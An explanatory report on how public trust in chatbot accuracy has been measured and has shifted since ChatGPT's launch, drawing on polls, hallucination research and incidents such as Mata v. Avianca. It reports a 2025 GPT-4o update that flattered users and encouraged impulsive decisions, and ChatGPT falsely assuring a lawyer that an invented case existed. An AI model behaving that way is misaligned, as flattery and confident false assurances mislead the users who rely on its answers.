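# How public beliefs about chatbot reliability have changed since the release of ChatGPT

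## How belief in a chatbot's reliability is measured

A chatbot is a consumer product, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that lets people converse with a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a computer system that learns probabilities from text and uses them to choose each piece of its answer in turn. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that by February 2026 about half of US adults used chatbots and six in ten read AI summaries, the LLM-written answers that search engines show above their ordinary results. Most of these answers are right, and newer products make fewer errors than older ones. Pollsters and psychologists have used very different methods to try to find out what the public believes about these errors. Their results are hard to interpret without some idea of how the errors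 arise.

### How an LLM produces a false answer

Developers first pretrain an LLM by adjusting it to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, large models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows regular patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. The result is often a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in any source. In the technical paper behind that explanation, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues derived a minimum rate for such errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if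 known, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Each of those dates looked like a correct one because the same process writes both. Later training could teach a model to reply "I don't know" instead. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. If only right answers count, o4-mini ranks higher. Human ratings can also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones.

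It is less settled whether a model's confidence helps identify its wrong answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports little difference between the confidence that models assigned to their right answers and to their wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that the internal probabilities of three older models distinguished right answers from wrong ones well above chance. But readers see only the wording of an answer, which conveyed very little of this information.

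Many chatbots can now search the web before answering, write from what they find, and link to it, which has reduced factual errors. Two OpenAI charts from the launch of GPT-5 in 2025 show results on FActScore, a test of factual claims in long answers. The model gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 3.7% without web access (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*) and 1.0% with it (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). Error rates are higher in real conversations, where OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* puts incorrect claims at 4.5% for the same model and 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. About one GPT-4o answer in five contained a major error, compared with one in twenty for gpt-5-thinking. Errors have continued to decline since then, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors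 than its predecessor in conversations that users had flagged as faulty.

The pages cited in an AI summary do not always support its claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked 98,020 claims from Google's AI summaries in spring 2026 and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. Most of these pages did not mention the claim, but in 2.7% of cases a page contradicted it. The true figure may be lower, because the checking software could not read social media and video pages. If all of those pages supported the claims that cited them, about 5% of claims would still be unsupported. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that only 57% of cited statements had support. The focus on health cannot explain the difference, because health was the best-supported topic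 in the spring study, at 95%. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, which were trending searches in the spring study and detailed patient-style questions in the September study. The checking software may also have contributed. Neither study's figure shows how often the summaries are wrong, because a statement can be true even if the cited page does not contain it. Agnoli and colleagues also found no relation between how well a summary matched its sources and how accurate it was.

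### The errors a user may meet

Invented facts and sources are the best-known chatbot errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different, made-up title. Chatbots also give outdated facts because their training text ends at some date, and without a search they describe prices, laws and office-holders as they were then.

Omissions are harder to notice, since every sentence in the answer may be true. Agnoli and colleagues had software grade Google's health summaries against physicians' lists of what a good reply should contain. The summaries earned 54% of the available points for accuracy but only 22% for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and warning signs. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and the resulting errors look to the user like confirmation.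 *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces sycophancy partly to training on human ratings, because raters prefer responses that agree with them.

When a survey asks people whether they have seen a chatbot make mistakes, they can report only the mistakes they noticed, and a made-up book title is much easier to notice than a missing warning.

### Four things that polls run together

In a poll, "trust in AI" can mean at least four things, which don't necessarily change together. It may refer to trust in the accuracy of answers, trust in the companies that make the products, or a view of what AI will do to society. A reporter may also infer trust from reliance, which is what people do with an answer, especially whether they act on it.

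Some polls ask specifically about accuracy. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how much of the time they could "trust the information generated by AI". Of those surveyed, 21% chose "most" or "almost all" of the time, 49% "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". In February 2026, YouGov (2026) asked about trust in AI generally, and 58% had little or none. Respondents to that broader question had to decide for themselves what they were trusting AI to provide, such as a correct answer, a safe car or an honest company.

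Gottfried and colleagues asked about companies separately. In February 2026, 59% had not too much or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024, although chatbot use had grown a great deal in between. Asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected it to be negative and 16% positive. Someone who fears that AI will threaten jobs can still believe what a chatbot says about a tax deadline, and the polls support this. AP-NORC (2026), the polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 52% of adults expected AI to do society more harm than good, while confidence in AI-generated information had risen since 2024.

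People can use AI for research without trusting it most of the time, because they can check what they read or keep to questions where a mistake does little harm. This may explain why 51% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll used AI for research while only 21% trusted it most of the time, which the pollsters saw as a striking contradiction. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), one participant reported trusting ChatGPT completely where an error would do no harm, but only about 70–80% where the answer had to be correct. Someone like this would have to pick one number to answer a poll question that doesn't specify a setting.

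The answer scale matters as much as the question. In December 2025 Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked British adults how far they trusted the accuracy of chatbot information, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". On health, law, elections, climate change and public services, between 63% and 70% trusted it at least somewhat. That is about three times the American figure if only Quinnipiac's two higher answers are counted, but including "only some of the time" raises the American figure to 70%. The samples and topics differ, so the match proves little about the two countries, but it does show how much a headline figure depends on which answers the pollster counts as trust.

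### Confidence, accuracy and reliance

None of these polls can tell whether the public trusts chatbots too much. For that, one needs to know how often the answers were right. Calibration is the closeness of the match between confidence and accuracy, and three simple quantities describe it and its consequences:

- Calibration gap = mean confidence − actual accuracy
- Overreliance rate = wrong answers acted on ÷ all wrong answers
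- Under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot 100 questions and 80 of the answers are right. On average, she thinks an answer has a 90% chance of being right, so she is overconfident, with a calibration gap of 90 − 80 = +10 percentage points. She acts on 88 of the answers and rejects 12.

| | Acts on it | Rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
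| Answer is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Her overreliance rate is 70%, because she used 14 of the 20 wrong answers, and her under-reliance rate is 7.5%, because she rejected 6 of the 80 right ones. She handled 80 answers correctly, using 74 right ones and rejecting 6 wrong ones. She would have done equally well by believing every answer, because her scepticism led her to reject as many right answers as wrong ones.

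Suppose a new version of the chatbot gets 95 answers right while her confidence stays at 90%. Her gap becomes −5 points, so she has gone from overconfident to underconfident even though her belief hasn't changed. Something like this could happen to a whole population as chatbots improve, so a rise or fall in trust is not enough to tell whether people's judgement has become better or worse.

Errors can also cancel out in an average. If someone is certain of half the answers and 60% sure of the other half, and 80% of the answers in each half are right, the gap is zero even though their confidence is off by 20 points in both halves. Researchers therefore often use the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, take the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. In this example, the expected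 calibration error is 20 points.

Steyvers and colleagues did this with real people. Participants each saw 40 questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions they generally put it too high. They were also poor at telling good answers from bad. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would rate the right one higher about 60% of the time, where a coin toss gives 50% and the models' internal probabilities managed 75–78%. Longer explanations raised their confidence without making them any better at this. (The authors use "calibration gap" for a different quantity, the distance between people's calibration and the model's own.)

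Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers, which showed how much they relied on the LLM. They went along with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the answers they rejected were right in 39%, so doubting the LLM did not help them on questions beyond their knowledge. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers chose many questions because the models were unsure about them, so the amount of overconfidence they found is weak evidence about everyday use today. The finding that people struggle to spot a bad answer from its wording is more likely to last.

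### Comparing one year with another

Most evidence of change comes from repeated cross-sections, which are surveys that ask a new sample the same question each time. When Quinnipiac University (2025) asked its trust question in April 2025, 22% trusted AI information most or almost all of the time. Eleven months later, 21% did. Individuals may have changed their minds even though the average barely changed, since a tenth of the public could have lost its trust while another tenth gained it. An average can also shift without anyone changing their mind if different people join the group in question (a composition effect), and many new people have become chatbot users since 2023.

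A panel survey questions the same people more than once, so it can count how many changed their answers. However, some members drop out, and repeated questioning may make the rest more alert to the subject. Pew's respondents belong to a standing panel, but its published trends compare percentages of the whole sample. Like cross-sectional surveys, these trends don't show how many individuals changed their answers.

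Differences in who answers a survey can also create false trends. Enock and Margetts recruited 2,002 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them to the UK population by age, gender and region. About 93% had used an LLM. A 2026 study by the pollster Ipsos for the BBC put the national figure at 58%. Treating the two figures as successive years of one trend would wrongly suggest that use had fallen sharply.

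Pew's question on chatbot use shows how a small revision can make results from different years no longer comparable. In August 2024, Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, but only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, which excluded the 28% who had heard nothing. In February 2026, it asked everyone "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would say yes to the old wording and probably no to the new, which should lower the later figure. Asking everyone can raise that figure or leave it unchanged.

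Comparisons between surveys depend on which respondents the percentages include. Pew reports chatbot use as a share of all adults, 33% in 2024 and 49% in 2026. Among only the people who were asked the question in 2024, however, about 46% said yes, and comparing that number with the 49% from 2026 would make it seem that use had hardly grown. Most of the sixteen-point rise is surely real, since AP-NORC found that daily chatbot use nearly doubled over the same two years, from 6% to 11%. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the rise comes from the new wording.

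## First impressions and first publicised errors, November 2022 to 2023

ChatGPT had more than a million users within days of its release on 30 November 2022. Journalists noticed it early, but online coverage rose sharply only in January and February 2023, according to data in the Columbia Journalism Review. Around that time, Microsoft built a ChatGPT-powered chatbot into its Bing search engine and Google announced a rival called Bard, now Gemini.

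Many people therefore heard about chatbots well before they used one. At the end of May 2023, the US public relations society PRSA published Pew Research Center figures in *Most Americans Know of ChatGPT, but Few Have Tried It, Surveys Find* (2023). They show that 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT, including 18% who had heard a lot about it, but only 14% had used it. According to Pew, the share who had used it did not reach 34% until early 2025.

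Awareness grew quickly in the Netherlands too. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) followed a panel of Dutch adults through 2023. By January or February, 56% of 1,212 respondents had heard of ChatGPT. Of those who hadn't, 38% had heard of it by the next round in March or April, and similar proportions of the remainder had heard of it by each later round. These rates imply that nearly nine in ten knew of it by the autumn. That is probably too high for the country as a whole, because respondents who hadn't heard of ChatGPT learned of it from the questionnaire.

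### Early errors and the people who caught them

On 6 February 2023, Google advertised Bard on Twitter with a short animation in which someone asks which discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard's third suggestion wrongly credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004 (Fortune, 2023), 17 years before the Webb telescope's launch. Reuters was the first to report the mistake. PetaPixel's *Google's Bard AI Chatbot Shares False Photo 'Fact' in its Debut* (2023) reports that Twitter users also spotted it, including one who had photographed such a planet. Neowin's *Google's Bard chatbot AI gets its facts wrong* names the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay among them.

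Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February, which OPB's *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (2023) attributes to the error. Investors may have had other reasons to sell, since Google was also presenting Bard at an event in Paris at about that time. Either way, the loss made the error famous. Google had picked the example, and nobody who approved the advertisement caught the error. A parent would have had even less reason to doubt Bard's answer, because astronomers do use the Webb telescope to study distant planets.

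Non-experts could spot some of Bard's other mistakes. In March, Fortune (2023) gave it practice questions from the mathematics part of the SAT, the US college admission test, and it got between 50% and 75% of them wrong. On multiple-choice questions, it often gave an answer that was not among the options. It sometimes got a question right when the reporter asked it again.

Other errors concerned real people. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, collected British headlines from the first five months of 2023. One headline reported that a mayor had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been jailed for bribery.

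The best-documented early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in a federal court in New York. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, looked for earlier rulings that would extend the deadline. His firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family.

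The judge later described what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked it to "provide case law", to "show me specific holdings" and to "show me more cases", and each time it made up cases. His colleague Peter LoDuca checked the document's style but none of the cases before signing it, and they filed it on 1 March.

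Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the rulings. In late April they handed over what ChatGPT had written. The texts bore the names of real judges and looked superficially like real decisions, but a careful reader could tell that something was wrong. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Another cites itself as a precedent. The lawyers eventually admitted that six of the rulings did not exist.

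At a hearing on 8 June, Schwartz told the judge he had assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". When he could not find the full *Varghese* ruling, he concluded that it might be unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. That would make sense if ChatGPT were a search engine, which can only return documents that already exist. When he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it had replied that the case "does indeed exist" and could be found in the two main legal databases.

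Schwartz said all this while trying to avoid a penalty, and Castel did not believe all of it. The judge rejected Schwartz's claim that in May, when the court threatened sanctions, he still could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases. By then Schwartz had read Avianca's objections, knew that the court had not found the cases, and had failed to find *Varghese* himself. His account of what he believed in March is more plausible, since a lawyer who knew the cases were fake would expect the other side to look them up.

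The ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reported that the lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000. Judge Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool. He faulted the lawyers mainly for continuing to defend the fake cases after others questioned them.

Astronomers caught the Bard error, and opposing lawyers with access to legal databases caught the invented rulings. Most people who ask a chatbot a question lack the expertise to check the answer and have no opponent with a motive to check it, so they depend much more on warnings from the companies and on news reports.

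### What the companies told users

The companies acknowledged that their chatbots made errors. Roe and Perkins cite OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT has no sense of truth and can therefore produce false answers. When Fortune tried Bard in March 2023, Google was asking users in a notice to rate the chatbot's responses and flag anything "offensive or unsafe". Such ratings can help a company improve its product, but users can only mark down errors they recognise, and a parent who believed the claim about the telescope would have given it a good rating.

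A general warning also leaves users to work out which answers are wrong. Schwartz had much more specific warnings than any on-screen notice could have given, from a failed search and the opposing side's brief, and he still found reasons to discount them. But he had a professional interest in the cases being real, so he may not be typical.

### Errors in the first year of news coverage

The press covered these incidents widely, along with many other topics related to chatbots. Several research teams have measured what share of the early coverage dealt with errors, and their figures range from almost none to half.

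González-Arias and López-García (2023), in *ChatGPT*, studied five Spanish newspapers over the first 100 days. They took the first 106 statements of opinion from each newspaper and sorted them by hand into eight topics. Sullivan, Kelly and McLaughlan (2023), in *ChatGPT in higher education*, coded whole articles about universities, so one article could count towards several themes. Roe and Perkins assigned each of their headlines a single theme. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024), software divided a far larger collection into 100 clusters, and pairs of researchers labelled each cluster with one of ten topics.

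| Study | Material | Errors and limitations | Other themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| González-Arias and López-García | 530 opinions in Spanish newspapers, November 2022 to March 2023 | 21.7% | Regulation 22.9%, education 6.9%, jobs 6.0% |
| Sullivan and colleagues | 100 articles on ChatGPT in universities, to February 2023 | 50% | Cheating and academic integrity 87–88% |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 UK headlines, January to May 2023 | Up to 11% | Impending danger 37%, explanation 26% |
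| Xian and colleagues | 24,827 English-language articles, January 2018 to November 2023 | No separate topic | Business, education, regulation and security, and others |

Much of the spread comes from differences in method. An article can mention mistakes in its text without putting them in the headline, which helps explain why the share is so much higher for the university articles than for the headlines. The figure for cheating is also high partly because Sullivan and colleagues were looking for articles that discussed academic integrity.

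The categories also cover more than accuracy. The Spanish figure of 21.7% includes complaints about bias and the observation that ChatGPT lacks human-like general intelligence. In the British study, the 11% covers a theme called "negative capabilities", which Roe and Perkins describe in one place as mistakes that had already happened and in another as unethical uses of AI. The share of headlines about wrong answers could therefore be well below 11%. Xian and colleagues sorted articles mainly by area of life, so a story about a chatbot inventing court cases had to go under a heading other than accuracy.

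Even so, the early coverage regularly discussed errors. In the Spanish articles, the opinion that writers most often expressed as their own was that ChatGPT makes significant mistakes. But a reader who only skimmed the headlines would have seen many more warnings about what AI might do to society than about its mistakes. A typical headline from the "impending danger" theme, "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", implies that chatbots work rather well.

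Researchers disagree about the overall tone of the coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) examined 5,846 articles from the year around the launch and found that coverage of AI rose tenfold and increasingly associated it with danger. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) looked at 10,902 headlines from November 2022 to March 2023 and found more positive than negative ones. Xian and colleagues also found a neutral to positive tone, but about an eighth of their articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases.

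It is also unclear how much the coverage changed people's minds. Dubèl and colleagues combined their survey with an analysis of 2,056 Dutch news articles from the outlets their respondents read. People exposed to more articles about ChatGPT were more likely to learn that it existed, with an estimated chance of 54% for someone with fairly high exposure and 45% for someone with fairly low exposure, other things being equal. But neither the tone of the coverage nor the importance it gave to ChatGPT had a detectable effect on how people expected ChatGPT to affect society. The survey did not ask about the accuracy of answers, and a concrete story like the Bard error might have had more influence on beliefs about that.

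### "Hallucination" becomes an everyday word

Computer scientists were already using "hallucination" for made-up output before ChatGPT came out. In 2023 the word reached the general public, and two dictionaries chose "hallucinate" as their word of the year. The University of Cambridge (2023) announced the Cambridge Dictionary's choice along with a new definition, in which an AI that hallucinates "produces false information", and gave the Bard advertisement and the invented court cases as examples. Smithsonian magazine's *'Hallucinate' Is Dictionary.com's Word of the Year for 2023* (2023) quotes Dictionary.com's definition, which adds that the system presents the information as true. This is closer to what misled Schwartz, who might have been more careful with an answer that sounded unsure. Dictionary editors pick words that attract a surge of interest, so their choice is better evidence of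 curiosity about chatbot errors than of how many people understood them.

One objection to the word "hallucinate" is that it misdescribes the fault. In its older sense, to hallucinate is to perceive something that isn't there, typically because of illness or drugs, but an LLM doesn't perceive anything. The word also suggests a temporary fault in a system that normally sees the world correctly, whereas an LLM produces true and false sentences in the same way. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist quoted by the University of Cambridge, said that the verb implies "an agent experiencing a disconnect from reality" and that its use shows how readily people attribute human qualities to AI.

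But people can use a metaphor without taking it literally, as they do when they talk about a computer's memory. Shevlin did not think the new usage pointed to a widespread belief that AI is sentient, and neither dictionary's new definition mentions perception. The announcement also gives "confabulation" as another name for these errors, a term from psychology for filling gaps in memory with invented details, without intending to deceive. It fits an LLM's behaviour better, but it is still a metaphor taken from the human mind, and far fewer people know it. The objection is right about how LLMs work, but for a user deciding whether to check an answer, it matters more that "hallucination" is familiar and conveys that a chatbot can make things up.

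### What people believed about accuracy in 2023

By the autumn of 2023, many Americans expected chatbots to get the news wrong. YouGov surveyed 1,147 US adults on 19–21 October for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. According to NewsGuard's *Few Americans Trust Generative AI Models to Avoid Spreading Misinformation* (2023), 52% thought it fairly or very likely that chatbots would produce false information on topics in the news, 10% thought it unlikely, and the remaining 38% took neither view.

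One of NewsGuard's chief executives concluded that users "have lost trust". But a single survey can't show that trust has fallen, and the respondents were adults in general, many of whom had probably never used a chatbot. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the subject, because it provides data for making AI answers about the news more reliable.

NewsGuard's tests seemed to justify the public's doubts. In January 2023, it prompted ChatGPT on the subjects of well-known false stories, and the chatbot repeated misinformation in 80% of the tests. A later version, built on GPT-4, did so in all of them. But NewsGuard chose these subjects because they were likely to produce false answers, so these figures are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT answered ordinary questions incorrectly.

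Surveys by the consulting firm Deloitte found much more confidence in generative AI, which includes chatbots and programs that create images, among people who had used it. In Britain, HRreview reported, 19% of respondents believed that it always produced factually accurate responses, compared with 43% of those who had used it. In Ireland, where Deloitte (2023) surveyed 1,000 people and published the results in November, 35% of users believed the same.

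Taken literally, this belief was wrong. Some respondents may only have meant that the answers were generally good, but they could not say so in reply to a question containing the word "always". The American respondents were asked a different question, about false information in one area where people had particular reason to worry about it, so the same public could have produced both results.

The gap between British users and everyone else is harder to explain. Using a chatbot may have raised people's confidence, or the people who already expected good answers may have been the first to try one. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations. In any case, many of these users had little experience with chatbots. Deloitte found that 51% of Irish respondents who had used generative AI had either tried it only once or twice or used it less than once a month. With so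 little use and no easy way to recognise a wrong answer, many may never have noticed one.

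## Errors in the news and in online discussion, 2024 to 2026

In 2023, people generally had to seek out a chatbot to be misled by one. Over the next two years, the kinds of errors that made the news changed as Google put AI summaries above its search results and more people turned to ChatGPT for personal advice.

### A refund, a pizza recipe and a flattering chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned advice from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid about C$1,630 for two flights and asked for a partial refund, which Air Canada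 refused.

The airline admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot's words were misleading and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But it told the tribunal that it was not liable for information the chatbot gave. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812, most of it damages. He also found it reasonable to believe the chatbot, since customers have no reason to think one part of a company's website is less accurate than another. Rivers did not expect a passenger to check the chatbot's answer against the rest of the airline's website, whereas the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had a professional duty to check their citations.

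The Washington Post and others covered the decision, and Business Law Today took it as a reminder that companies are liable for their AI tools. However, Moffatt used the chatbot nearly three weeks before ChatGPT came out, and the law firm McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution* that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. One of the best-known "AI errors" may therefore not have involved an LLM.

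Google introduced its AI summaries, called AI Overviews, to all US users in May 2024, and users soon began sharing absurd ones. Fortune (2024) reported that one summary recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Others described running with scissors as good exercise and eating rocks as a good source of minerals.

Google wrote soon afterwards, in the blog post *AI Overviews*, that summaries like these are not usually hallucinations. The advice about rocks came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, and almost nobody else had written about the subject. Other examples, such as the one about glue, came from sarcastic forum posts. The software reported what these joke sources said, so a user who only checked whether the linked page supported the summary would have found that it did.

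Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It limited the use of satire and forum posts, and it stopped showing summaries for some kinds of question, but Fortune found the glue advice still appearing in June. Google also complained of a "very large number" of faked screenshots, including some with dangerous advice about depression and smoking in pregnancy. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, some of the AI errors the public heard about at the time never happened.

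Google said the summaries were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that it also shows above some results, but it did not say how often the summaries were wrong. It also reported that fewer than one in 7 million queries produced a summary that broke its content policies, but those policies cover harmful or obscene material, not ordinary mistakes.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because it was too sycophantic: it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 30 April, the software developer Simon Willison called this "a big story" and wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about it (Willison, 2025).

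OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blames the model's sycophancy on a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the update seemed slightly off. But the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

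The GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew, showed that users may reward a chatbot's errors. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and promised to block releases over problems such as hallucination, even if users rated them well.

Lawyers kept filing citations invented by chatbots after *Mata v. Avianca*. The number of known filings is a poor measure of whether chatbots are improving. More lawyers now use chatbots, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look up unfamiliar cases, so the number can rise even if chatbots invent citations less often.

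### Testing chatbots with false claims

None of these stories shows how often chatbots are wrong. NewsGuard tested ChatGPT with well-known false stories in 2023 and later began testing the leading chatbots regularly. Its analysts ask the chatbots about false claims that are spreading online and record whether each response repeats the claim, corrects it or does neither. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) covers 330 responses from 11 chatbots in June 2025. The table below compares its results with those in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). For every month except July, the last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

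| Month | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's September 2025 headline correctly reported that the rate of false information had nearly doubled in a year, but the share of accurate corrections also rose, from about half to about two-thirds. Both could rise because chatbots had stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard attributes the drop in refusals to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposes them to propaganda sites. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than in the headline figure.

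The figures also vary a lot from month to month. The false share fell from 28% in June 2025 to 20% in July, then rose to 35% in August. Chatbots are unlikely to have changed that much in a few weeks, so the choice of claims probably affects the results a great deal. A comparison between two Augusts may therefore partly reflect which rumours were circulating. In January 2026 the share was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

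The differences between products were even larger. Euronews (2025) reported that in August 2025, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and ChatGPT repeated 40%. Two people who disagreed about whether chatbots are reliable could therefore both have been right about the one they used.

### The broadcasters' study of news answers

NewsGuard designs its questions to be difficult. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, instead used questions that audiences had asked, such as "Who is the Pope?" For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 of these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers. They did not know which chatbot had written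 each one, according to the German broadcaster DW, which took part.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The EBU publicised this figure most, but it includes problems other than false statements. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing links and links to pages that did not support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, far more than the other chatbots, but all four had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

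Many of the factual errors came from outdated information rather than invention. Three chatbots named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Answers about fast-moving or disputed events had the most problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. A user who mostly asked questions like the one about the World Cup would have had good reason to trust the answers.

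The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, so its journalists could compare the two rounds. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

The BBC graded only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. With samples of that size, a fall of 14 points is very unlikely to be chance, but a fall of six points easily could be. The comparison may also understate how much the products had improved, because the first round used paid versions of at least three of the chatbots and the second used free ones.

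When the EBU (2025) published the results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures, although the companies had by then replaced the models tested. The study still describes the free chatbots of mid-2025 well, but it does not reliably show how often current ones are wrong.

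### Newer tests and the errors that remain

Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a similar test by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

That figure conflicts much less than it seems to with OpenAI's own finding that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims in real conversations were incorrect, because an answer can contain many claims. If each answer contains ten claims, each with a 4.5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then 37% of answers will contain at least one error. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which would make the share lower, but questions about elections are probably harder than average, which would make it higher.

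Comparisons between different tests can also create a false impression that nothing has changed. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* cites a test from more than a year earlier in which ChatGPT's search tool was completely wrong on 57% of 200 queries, and says such numbers "have not improved". Forum AI asked different questions and counted errors differently, so its results can't show whether error rates have improved since the earlier test.

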